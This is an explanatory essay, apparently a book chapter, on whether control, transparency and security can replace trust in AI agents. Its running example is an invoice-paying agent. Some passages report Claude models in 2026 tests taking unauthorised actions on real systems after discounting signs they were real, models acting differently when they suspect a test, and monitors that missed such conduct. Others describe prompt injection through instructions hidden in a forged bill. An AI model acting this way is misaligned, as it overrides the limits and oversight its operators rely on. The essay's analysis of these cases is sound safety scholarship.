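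*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what people overseeing an AI system need. They must know that they are allowed to override the system, and their training should include cases where it is wrong. They also need the relevant information when they decide, and overriding the system should not harm their careers. The last requirement is easy to overlook. For example, if a company judges a clerk by how many bills he clears in an hour, every payment he stops to investigate counts against him.

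Meaningful control is a higher standard than controllability, but it is less of an alternative to trust. The driving instructor's brake pedal works with even the worst learner, whereas tracking depends mostly on the agent itself. An agent that pays the right bills for the right reasons, and would have refused a forged one, comes close to having the competence and willingness that strict trust is about. To find out whether the agent is under meaningful control, a director therefore has to learn much of what she would need to know to trust it.

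She can reduce this demand by simplifying the agent's task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it had its own lanes. Similarly, the bank could let the agent pay only into accounts on an approved list. The agent would then not have to recognise a forged bill that gives a new account number, though it could still overpay a supplier on the list.

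### What kind of substitute is control?

Control can replace trust to the extent that it catches mistakes. In the formula, each additional mistake by the agent adds an average of 1 − *c* uncorrected wrong payments. If the clerk fixes 39% of the mistakes, the agent's reliability matters about 60% as much as it would without him. If he fixed 89%, as Anthropic's automated check does, it would matter about 11% as much. The director might then let the agent pay small bills without forming much of an opinion about its reliability, but she would still want one before letting it pay for a factory. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, although they would have to do so much more carefully than the testers did.

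The stronger claim, that control makes all trust unnecessary, fails because somebody or something has to do the controlling. The director may merely rely on the bank's software and on an automated check, as she relies on a shelf, but she doesn't merely rely on the people behind the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who can override his plane's collision-avoidance system. He should check before take-off that the plane will let him do what he may have to do, but he can't inspect every part himself, so he has to rely on "the expertise and good will of numerous others," including engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Even on Baier's demanding account, relying on people's good will can be trust.

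## Does transparency replace trust or support it?

The pilot has to count on engineers and mechanics partly because he can't inspect every part of his plane. Companies that sell AI systems often answer doubts about them by promising to show customers what the systems do and why. A finance director who could see exactly how her invoice agent decides might no longer need to trust it, or she might for the first time have a good reason to trust it. Philosophers have defended both views, and some think transparency can do harm.

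### Reasons as well as results

The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that trust requires transparency. He imagines giving money to a broker who is good at her job and would never steal from him. She knows he is committed to fighting climate change, but she invests his money in coal power plants. He could reasonably feel betrayed even if he earned a good return.

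Von Eschenbach concludes that he needs more than competence and honesty about money to judge the broker trustworthy. He also needs good reason to believe that she will act on his behalf, which includes respecting his values, and for that he needs some insight into how and why she acts. Deep learning systems rarely give their users this insight, because they work by combining a huge set of numbers adjusted during training rather than by following rules that someone wrote. He therefore thinks that people can rely on such systems but lack grounds to trust them.

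Von Eschenbach asks for the reasons behind a particular decision, which computer scientists call local interpretability. In his view, trust doesn't need global interpretability, an understanding of the whole system. A complete description of a broker's brain would not help her client, and a patient can trust a doctor without studying biochemistry if he understands that the doctor chose the treatment for the sake of his health.

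The broker example supports a weaker conclusion than his. The client lacked information about some of the results he cared about. He could have found the coal plants in a list of his investments without knowing the broker's reasons. Similarly, a director who wants small suppliers paid first can check the payment dates.

An agent's reasons matter more when different ways of deciding could have produced the same results. For example, the agent that pays bills might check purchase orders, or it might just pay senders that look familiar. To find out which it does, the director needs to either know something about how it decides or test it with a forged bill.

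People also trust others without ever asking about their reasons, as when a man gives his oldest friend his spare keys. Von Eschenbach's definition doesn't count this as trust unless the man has first judged, on good evidence, that his friend is trustworthy. Von Eschenbach's argument works better as a claim about when trust is well placed than about when it exists.

Even then, the person who trusts the system may not be the one who sees its reasons. Von Eschenbach accepts that most users will never understand an explanation of a deep learning system. In his medical example, the patient trusts the doctor, who trusts a technician, who understands the explanation. He suggests that people should ask whether they can trust the whole arrangement of people and machines. The director might likewise rely on an engineer who has examined the agent, but then she needs grounds for trusting the engineer.

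### Openness as a form of control

In *Preface for The Transparency Society*, the philosopher Byung-Chul Han rejects the idea that transparency creates trust. When information is very easy to get, he writes, "the social system switches from trust to control." His claim extends Simmel's point that full knowledge removes the need for trust.

Whether Han is right about the invoice agent depends on what the information is about. Suppose the director gets a message about every payment and can cancel any of them. She is then controlling the agent, as Han would expect, and this helps her do without strict trust in it. But if she learns from a reliable engineer that the agent cannot pay into an account that is missing from the approved list, she has a reason for strict trust in the agent, and she can use this knowledge for the next thousand payments without looking at any of them.

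Easy access to information also falls far short of full knowledge. The director may have every payment on her screen and still not know which ones are wrong.

Han's description of society leaves the direction of cause and effect unclear. He notes that people insist on transparency at a time when trust has already lost much of its meaning. If distrust came first and led people to demand information, withholding the information would not restore trust. Prokopijević (2026), in *The ambivalence of transparency*, likewise connects transparency with more surveillance, suspicion and conspiracy theories. This too is an interpretation of political culture, and it doesn't show how much of the suspicion would exist without transparency.

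### Evidence that people can judge

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a more practical objection in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. In a passage that the website New Work in Philosophy quotes, she says that people who know everything they write will become public "may massage the truth." Her examples include head teachers and employers who write references so bland that the reader learns nothing from them.

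Suppose the director is hiring a clerk, and a new law lets applicants read their references. A former employer who thought an applicant was careless with large sums may now write only that he was punctual. The director can't tell this reference from an honest one about a clerk with no faults, so the law has made references less useful to her even though it has made them more open.

O'Neill thinks people should try to trust only the trustworthy, and that they need evidence they can assess for themselves. Publishing information doesn't guarantee that they get such evidence, because they may be unable to find, understand or check what is published. The firm that sells the invoice agent could publish a 400-page technical report that the director has no means of judging. The firm would help her more by letting her clerk run 50 of her company's old bills, including some known forgeries, through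 the agent. The clerk knows the right answers, so he can check the agent's results himself.

The choice of evidence can still mislead her. If the firm picks the 50 bills, it may pick easy ones. The test is more informative if the clerk chooses the bills and the firm doesn't see them first.

### Experts who have to explain themselves

Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops O'Neill's criticism and makes it more pessimistic. It argues that experts often have reasons that outsiders can't follow, so when they have to justify their decisions to the public, they may hide their real reasons and invent others. Even perfectly honest experts may stop acting on reasons that they can't explain.

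An experienced clerk might hold back a bill because something about its wording bothers him. If he has to justify every delay to an auditor who has never handled invoices, he can invent a reason the auditor will accept, which misleads the auditor about how he works. Or he can pay the bill, and the company loses the benefit of his experience.

Nguyen still thinks experts should face scrutiny. A dishonest clerk could also say that something about a bill bothers him while he waits for the supplier to bribe him. An outsider can't tell an honest expert from a corrupt one by asking for a reason, because either may be unable to give one that the outsider would accept. Nguyen therefore thinks society needs both trust and transparency and has to accept painful compromises between them.

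The compromise is easier if the audience can be small and well informed. A second experienced clerk may see what was odd about the wording, and he could notice if the first clerk's doubts always concerned suppliers with money to spare. The director could ask him to review the delayed bills and report to the auditor.

An AI agent's design could cause something similar to the loss of expertise that Nguyen describes, even though the agent doesn't feel watched as a clerk does. The company might allow the agent to hold back a bill only for one of ten reasons that the auditors understand. The agent would then pay a forged bill that looked suspicious for some other reason. The company may accept this loss of accuracy because the ten reasons are easier to check.

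### The system, the decision and the organisation

People who disagree about transparency often mean information about different things. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) reviews 78 mostly academic texts and distinguishes trust in a technology from trust in the organisation behind it and trust in wider structures such as laws. A clear explanation of one system may do nothing to reassure someone who worries that AI companies in general operate without restraint.

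Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe three kinds of knowledge about the system itself, following the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A person may know how an algorithm works as a whole, how programmers have written it in code, or how it ran on a particular occasion. The last of these overlaps with transparency about a single decision. For the director, the main differences look like this:

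| What she gets information about | What she could verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system: its instructions, its data and the steps it follows | That the software compares each account number with the approved list before it pays | Whether this worked on Tuesday, and what the agent does with a bill unlike any in its tests |
| A single decision: the bill, the purchase order and the factors behind the payment | That the bill matched the order and the agent paid the right sum | Whether those factors really led to the payment, and whether they would do so next time |
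| The organisation: its tests, known faults and rules about responsibility | That the firm has tested the agent with forged bills and accepts liability for certain losses | Whether the firm left out bad results, and how well the agent handles this company's suppliers |

Information about one decision can settle a specific suspicion. Durán and Pozzi describe a system that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were in the low-income group. Someone might suspect that the system had counted his origin against him. A report on how much each piece of information influenced the result attributed it to his marital status, relationship and education instead. This answers the suspicion about his origin, but it doesn't show whether his income was low.

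Suppliers need different information than the director does. Knowles and colleagues note that people affected by an AI system may care less about how it works than about why it reached its decision. They discuss counterfactual explanations, which tell a person why one thing happened and not another. A supplier might learn that the agent would have paid his bill if he had included an order number. He can then add the number, even if he knows nothing about AI and doesn't trust the agent.

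### Can anyone trust the explanation?

The explanation often comes from a second program, which builds a simpler model of how the first one behaves. Durán and Pozzi object that this leads to a regress. The second program may be biased or miss something important, so its users need a reason to believe it. If they use a third program to explain the second, they have the same problem. They must either continue until they reach something people can check, which may take too long to be useful, or accept one of the programs on faith.

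The regress is less serious if people can test an explanation without relying on another explanation. Suppose the director reads that the agent paid a bill because of its order number. She can arrange for the bank to block the payment, then submit a copy of the bill without the number. If the agent still tries to pay, the order number was not necessary for the decision. A few such tests don't prove the explanation right, but they give her evidence that doesn't come from the program that wrote the explanation.

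A true explanation can also influence people in the wrong way. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that showing people the factors behind an algorithm's output can be manipulative even when it doesn't exploit a weakness in them. On the view he favours, influence is manipulative when the person exerting it wants a certain effect and is indifferent to whether the method helps others see good reasons. For example, a firm might test five accurate explanations of the same payment and keep the one that makes customers click "approve" most often. The firm would not have chosen that explanation to help the director decide well.

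### A good record instead of an explanation

The philosopher Juan Durán has proposed a way to justify believing an algorithm's results without seeing inside it. He and his colleagues call it computational reliabilism and first applied it to computer simulations. As Durán and Pozzi explain it, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives scientifically valuable results more often than not.

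Evidence that an AI system is reliable comes from three sources. The first is technical performance, including error rates and the quality of the tests that measured them. The second is scientific practice, such as whether the system draws on theories and data that experts in the field accept. The third is debate, in which other people examine, dispute and try to repeat the results.

Durán and Pozzi illustrate this with BenevolentAI, a machine learning system for finding drugs. Its output included baricitinib as a possible treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could cause more herpes infections in certain patients, and the team behind the system agreed and advised caution for those patients. The debate gave people better grounds for believing the result, within narrower limits, without anyone having to explain how the algorithm had found the drug.

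The director could use the same kinds of evidence. She could look at the agent's error rate in a well-designed trial, ask whether its procedure follows good accounting practice, and find out whether auditors at other companies have looked for faults. None of this requires her to understand a deep learning system.

But an overall record can hide the failures that matter most. If 2 of the 2,000 bills in a month are forgeries, an agent that pays both and handles the rest correctly is right 99.9% of the time. It easily meets the standard of being right more often than not, but it missed every forgery. The director would need a separate record for forged bills. Durán and Pozzi raise the same worry about a medical system that is usually right and then tells a patient with cancer that he is healthy.

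They also warn about "the tyranny of the few," where each indicator has too much influence on the verdict because only a few are available. A new agent may come with only one impressive error rate, which the seller may have measured itself.

Computational reliabilism therefore still depends on transparency about the organisation. The director doesn't need to see inside the agent, but she needs to know who tested it, on which bills, and whether they reported the failures. She also needs some reason to think future bills will resemble the ones in the tests.

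A good record does not always make a system acceptable to use. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. A judge who sent someone to prison because of the curve of their mouth would violate their rights, even if that figure were correct. Von Eschenbach's demand for reasons is hard to resist here, because the accused is entitled to a decision that is properly grounded as well as accurate. Suppliers mostly want to be paid the right sum on time, so a good record can do more to justify using an invoice agent.

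Durán and Pozzi treat both transparency and computational reliabilism as ways to justify reliance. On many philosophical accounts, trust also requires an "extra factor" such as good will or commitment, and neither an explanation nor a record can show that a machine has it. But either can still support strict trust as Castelfranchi and Falcone define it.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

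In the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Explainability was clearly not the only factor in trust, and possibly not the main one.

A positive correlation between transparency and trust is not necessarily good. If the director learns from an explanation that the agent ignores order numbers, she should trust it less. In an experiment that measures only whether trust goes up, this explanation would count as a failure, even though it gave her the information she needed.

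Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants answered law school admission questions or judged whether reviews were positive, with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Only some participants saw explanations of its recommendations. The AI's help improved people's results, but the explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

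Seeing the whole model can even make mistakes harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 people across several experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price from features such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the features and the same predicted price.

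Participants who saw a simple calculation understood the model well enough to be better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw the calculation were worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded people. A director who studies the agent's explanation of a payment might similarly forget to ask why a small office has ordered 300 chairs.

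The amount of detail also affects trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course whose grades came from a system that adjusted the marks other students gave them. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also got a short explanation of the procedure. When they got more detail, including the original marks, the benefit disappeared. Some of them may have found something to object to in the marks, so the added detail could have made their trust more accurate, but we can't tell from the lower trust alone.

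These experiments concern information about a system or its decisions, whereas *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied openness about using AI at all. Across 13 experiments, participants placed less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI than in people who didn't mention it. In one setting, students judged a professor who had used AI for grading. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI.

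This gives a company a reason to keep quiet if it expects nobody to find out. If the director tells suppliers that an AI agent now pays their bills, some of them may trust the company less, even though its payments are as accurate as before. She may still be right to tell them. Their earlier trust may have depended on the false belief that a person was reading the bills, and a supplier who knows the truth can decide to check his payments more carefully.

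### How far people can inspect current models

Participants in the apartment experiments could see the entire calculation on one screen, which nobody can do with the large language model behind a modern agent. But many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a director or an automated monitor can read it.

This written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what the agent does. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

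Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe such a list in words and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the second copy rebuilds the numbers well, the description must contain much of the information in them.

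Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions pointed to cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. A director who worries that her agent behaves differently in trials can't get this kind of information from the payment log.

The descriptions are still not direct reports of what the model computes. The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers and doesn't explicitly reward true or readable ones. In principle, the two copies could come to use a word in a way that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

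The Anthropic team that Lindsey describes used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

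Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the models themselves. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of the apparent disorder inside them came from flaws in early designs and in researchers' tools. He writes that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known early image model were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100% are after ordinary improvements to the design. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, someone who knows what each neuron responds to would still have to work out how a great many of them together led the agent to pay a particular bill.

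The director can't do that work herself, and she can't check a translation of the agent's activations either. But she can ask how well the translation tool does when people already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind. AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and agents with the new tool did better than those without it. If engineers hid a fault in 20 copies of the invoice agent and the tool helped find it in 18, the director could understand that result without understanding the agent or the tool.

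## Can security create trust?

Even if engineers found every fault in the invoice agent today, somebody could break into it next week. Security is meant to prevent this, and software companies often present it as a reason to trust them. When online shopping was still new, businesses feared that customers would stay away unless technology made them feel safe. Nissenbaum (2001), in *Securing Trust Online*, called the proposed solution "trust through security" and argued that it rests on a misunderstanding of trust.

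Nissenbaum discusses only trust in people and organisations, and calls trust in hardware and software "confidence". Her argument therefore applies directly to the firm that sold the agent and to the bank's staff, but it applies to the agent itself only if the agent is enough like a trustee with motives.

She sorts security measures into three groups. Access control, such as passwords and firewalls, keeps out unwanted people and programs. Transparency of identity lets users know whom they are dealing with, through means such as fingerprints or digital signatures. Her example is Snow White, who would have refused the apple if she had known who was offering it. Surveillance means watching or recording what people do. Such records helped the authorities find the person who wrote Melissa, a virus that spread by email in 1999. The invoice agent might have one measure of each kind: a password for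 the bank, a check of the digital signature on each bill, and a payment log.

Nissenbaum grants that security sounds like a plausible way to create trust. People online often can't see a face, check a reputation or recognise a familiar setting, and security can replace some of these clues. If a digital signature shows that this month's bill comes from the same supplier as last month's, the supplier can build a track record. But she thinks security goes too far in some ways and not far enough in others to create trust.

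### If security were perfect

Nissenbaum imagines that all these security measures work perfectly. Nobody could then do any harm, and she thinks people would have certainty instead of trust. Someone in a room with a violent psychopath whose limbs are shackled may feel safe, but does not trust him. This is the argument from residual uncertainty applied to security. She adds that trust could not grow either, because the shackled man cannot choose to behave well. Players in the contract experiments had the same difficulty building trust when their partners were forced to share the money.

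The example of the psychopath makes the argument look stronger than it is, because anyone who knows he is violent already has a reason to distrust him. If guards instead shackled everyone who visited a building, they would learn nothing about which visitors were dangerous, but they would have no particular reason to distrust any of them.

Shackles also prevent only some kinds of harm. If a shackled visitor shouts that the building is on fire, the guards have to decide whether to believe him. Similarly, the bank's list of approved accounts restricts whom the agent can pay, but the director still has to trust the agent to pay the right amounts. Even perfect security would make trust unnecessary only for the harms it prevents.

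Nissenbaum's first criticism applies only to perfect security, which nobody achieves. She describes security experts as fighting an endless battle, closing one hole only until the next attack. When security is imperfect, adding more can help, and she accepts that well-designed security might make people safe enough, and leave them free enough, for trust to develop.

She also objects that an internet secure enough to provide certainty would restrict whom people could meet, what they could do and whether they could stay anonymous. She prefers the approach of a café with a sign asking customers to be considerate of people waiting for tables. Nobody forces customers to leave, so those who do show that they are considerate.

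This objection carries little weight in the invoice case. The company loses almost nothing if its agent can't pay strangers, and nobody wants the agent to express itself. Nissenbaum lists banks, prisons and nuclear power plants among the places where high security is good and even necessary, and where people welcome the certainty that Posner valued over trust.

### The people who are allowed in

Nissenbaum argues that security falls short of creating trust because it is mostly directed against outsiders. It does much less about insiders, the people and organisations that have permission to access a system. A firewall, for instance, doesn't stop a company that users have let in. Her examples from 2001 are respectable companies that tracked people's browsing, collected their data without asking and filled their mailboxes with advertising.

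She compares this with physical safety. People lock their doors against strangers, but strangers committed only 22% of American murders in which the relationship between killer and victim was known. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because locked doors may be one reason strangers kill so few people. It does show that people who lock their doors still face a great deal of danger from people they know.

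Insiders also matter because trust depends on motives as well as actions. Nissenbaum cites Tom Tyler's research on people's dealings with the police and the courts, which found that their reactions depended more on the motives they attributed to the officials than on whether they won their cases. Suppose the director learns that the firm behind her agent sells information about her suppliers to her competitors. Better encryption would not restore her trust in the firm, even if it made her data completely safe from hackers.

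Unlike the first criticism, this one applies whether or not security is perfect. The company always has to worry about insiders, and if its security is flawed, it has to worry about outsiders too.

Companies can monitor insiders as well as outsiders. A payment log records what a clerk does as well as what a thief does, and the company can restrict what the clerk is allowed to pay. But it can't remove all his permissions, because somebody has to pay the bills. If he uses his own password to pay a fake bill from his brother, he is misusing access he was given, so rules that limit access to authorised people can't prevent it.

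### "Trusted" as a warning

Computer security engineers use the word "trusted" in almost the opposite way to everyone else. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, in *Trustworthy humans and machines*, quote a textbook definition by the security engineer Ross Anderson, in which a trusted component is "one whose failure can break the security policy" (the rules about who may do what), while a trustworthy component is "one that won't fail." Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, says more bluntly that "trusted components are those that can hurt you."

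Trust in this sense means dependence, not an attitude. If the company's money depends on a piece of the bank's software, that software is trusted, even if the director has never heard of it. Engineers therefore want as little of this kind of trust as possible.

Suppose the payments are secure only if ten components all work, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work throughout the year is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90%. If engineers redesign the system to depend on only three such components, the chance rises to about 97%. This reduces trust in the engineers' sense, because security depends on fewer components, and it gives the director a better reason to trust the system in her sense.

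Gollmann traces how the two meanings became confused. In the 1980s, engineers called the parts of a system that enforced its security the "trusted computing base", and reserved "trustworthy" for components with evidence that they would not fail. Later, the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defined "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehaviour. It then said these components help show whether a computer is trustworthy. A customer who sees "trusted" on a label may assume that somebody has checked the product, but in the older sense the word meant only that the product's failure would be dangerous.

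He also warns against reading limited access as a sign of distrust. Companies working together on a project usually give each other access only to what the project requires. Similarly, a clerk without the payroll password may not need it. If so, his employer can truthfully tell him that, though it might not console him, given how the workers in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment reacted to limits.

Some security claims come with mathematical proofs, but these still leave room for trust because they depend on simplifying assumptions, as Jensen points out in *The Importance of Trust in Computer Security*. Traditional security technologies assume that users are either malicious or benevolent, competent and well informed about the rules. If a proof assumes that a company's employees know the rules, the company still has to find out whether they do.

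### The compiler that hid its own fault

The best-known demonstration that checking has limits is a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack on a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. It had three steps:

1. He altered the compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
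2. He added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations into the new version.
3. He translated the altered compiler once, installed the result and deleted both alterations from the source code. From then on, clean source code produced a corrupted compiler, which produced a corrupted password program.

Somebody could now read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." By this standard nobody could trust any software, because even programmers who write their own compilers don't build their own chips. Thompson suggests a more useful conclusion in the lecture's subtitle, that perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

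The computer scientist David Wheeler later described a way to detect the attack. An engineer uses a second, unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with either compiler, and translating the same code always gives the same output, the final result should be identical to what the suspect compiler produces from that source code.

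With this check, the engineer has to trust the second compiler instead, but much less. It can have plenty of faults as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden alteration. If each compiler independently had a 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance that both were would be 1 in 10,000, and an attacker would also have to corrupt them in matching ways. By contrast, a failure in any one of the payment system's ten components was enough to compromise it.

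AI models are harder to check in this way. Much of a model's behavior depends on its training data, so engineers can read the whole training program without learning how the model will behave. They also can't expect a different company's training run to produce an identical model for comparison.

### Zero trust

Many organisations now say they follow a "zero trust" approach to security, which sounds like an attempt to do without trust altogether. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the approach. Older networks had strong outer defences, but anyone who got past them could move around freely. In a zero trust network, nobody gets access just for being inside the building or using a company laptop. A component called the policy engine decides whether to grant access based on who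 is asking, the state of their device and sometimes their recent behaviour.

Rose and colleagues compare the older design to an airport, where everyone who passes the security checkpoint can mingle in the boarding area. A zero trust design makes the area beyond each checkpoint as small as possible. For the invoice agent, this could mean a login that lets it pay bills but not open the payroll.

The name "zero trust" is misleading, because the approach removes only trust that people get automatically. Rose and colleagues say that it reduces uncertainty but can't eliminate it. The approach also makes the policy engine extremely important. An administrator who can change the engine's rules might make a mistake or an unapproved change, so Rose and colleagues recommend recording and auditing every change, which leaves the company dependent on the auditors.

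Zero trust therefore moves trust from thousands of employees and devices to a few components and the people who run them. This is often worthwhile, because a company can watch one policy engine more closely than 5,000 laptops. But a fault in the engine can affect all 5,000 laptops at once.

The approach limits the damage insiders can do but does not solve the insider problem. In an example from the guideline, an attacker who has taken over a human resources employee's account and computer may be able to open the employee database, but the rules should keep the attacker out of everything else.

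### An AI agent as an insider

The invoice agent has to be an insider because it needs the bank password and permission to pay. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) argues that traditional security controls are not enough for software that can improvise while using legitimate credentials. American authorities have begun to respond. *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency added advice on AI to its guide on insider threats. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go wrong, from preparing for incidents to reporting them.

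An agent can also turn an outsider into something like an insider. The forger who hides instructions in a bill doesn't need the bank password, because the agent already has it. If the agent follows the instructions, the policy engine receives a payment request from the right agent, on the right computer, at the usual time. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker was not allowed to do. Nissenbaum's line between outsiders and insiders is hard to draw when anyone who can email the company can send instructions to its agent.

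### A wall with an open door

In 2026, several AI systems broke into real organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find hidden information by attacking simulated systems. The company wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that normally block such attacks. This was safe only if the exercises were cut off from the internet, and the models' instructions said they were.

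In fact, a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew this, and some of the models gained access to real systems. The isolation was a trusted component in Anderson's sense, and Anthropic had relied on it when deciding which other safeguards to leave out. Wrongly believing that a system is isolated can be more dangerous than knowing that it is not, because people who believe it take fewer precautions.

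Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits what people want), since the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic no longer found this explanation sufficient when it published a longer assessment in September, which also covered a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Isolating the models would have prevented the incidents, but so would using a model that stopped when it saw signs that a target was real.

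Fixing the isolation would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

Adding more safeguards helps only if they don't fail for the same reason. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught three of the incidents. The tools that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a tool that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because it classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning.

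Anthropic's first search for further incidents, which covered about 141,000 test runs, missed some runs with internet access. A much larger search scanned about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other incidents of similar or greater severity, but that result depends partly on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude.

Anthropic also arranged for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get the same kind of access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews. This makes the researchers insiders too, and attackers have already targeted METR. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March, and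 in May had tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

Outside investigators are still worth using despite these incidents. METR's staff and interests differ from Anthropic's, so the two are less likely to make or hide the same mistake. Wheeler's second compiler is useful for much the same reason.

### Secure against whom?

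The security expert Bruce Schneier gives security a larger role in creating trust than Nissenbaum does. His *AI and Trust* (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on someone's character, from social trust, which rests on strangers being reliable and predictable. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technologies support social trust. An Uber driver and passenger are strangers, but ratings and constant surveillance let each be confident that the other won't cheat or attack them.

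Nissenbaum would say that the passenger has safety but not trust. Part of this disagreement is about words. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the app raises the passenger's broad trust but gives her little reason for strict trust in the driver. But whichever term we use, Schneier is right that without the app she might never have got into a stranger's car.

Schneier considers trust in AI a security problem, because somebody will usually have a reason to manipulate a system that other people rely on. He worries most about integrity, meaning that data and software are correct and nobody has improperly changed them. The bill with hidden instructions is an attack on integrity, because the forger changes what the agent does without needing to steal a secret or shut anything down.

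He says that people won't trust an AI system, however accurate it is, if nobody can guarantee that it hasn't been hacked. Shortly afterwards he says that people will trust AI systems even though the systems are not trustworthy. The second prediction seems more likely, since few users ask for such a guarantee. The first makes more sense as advice about when to trust an AI system than as a prediction.

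An AI system can also be a problem even when nobody has hacked it. Schneier calls many online services "double agents" because they seem to work for their users while secretly serving the companies that own them. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel pays the chatbot's owner. The firm that sold the invoice agent might design it to pay some suppliers early in return for a commission from them. Better security would only make the agent favour those suppliers more reliably. This is Nissenbaum's insider problem again, and Schneier proposes to address it with laws that bind the companies behind AI systems.

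### Applying the rules and writing them

Degli-Esposti and Arroyo distinguish dependability from trustworthiness, comparing it to the difference between applying a policy and writing one. A dependable system does what its rules require, even under attack. Trustworthy people write rules that take proper account of those who depend on the system. In these terms, the agent that favours some suppliers is dependable, but the people who wrote its rules are not trustworthy.

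Cryptocurrency provides an example of dependability without enough judgement. Its inventor proposed it as a way to make payments "without relying on trust." In June 2016, an anonymous user exploited a loophole in code on the Ethereum network and took about $55 million. The code worked as written, but it had no way to distinguish a customer from a thief. People had to create a new version of the network's history in which the victims got their money back. Some users kept the old version, so there are now two networks.

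Degli-Esposti and Arroyo agree with Nissenbaum that security at best provides certainty, but they think that is enough for some people. Someone with enough control over a trustee needs it only to be dependable. Someone who depends on a trustee and can't control it or leave also needs it to be competent, honest and benevolent. The director can choose another agent if this one performs badly. A small supplier who sells only to her company has no say in which agent pays him, so he needs somebody at the company to care whether he is paid on time.

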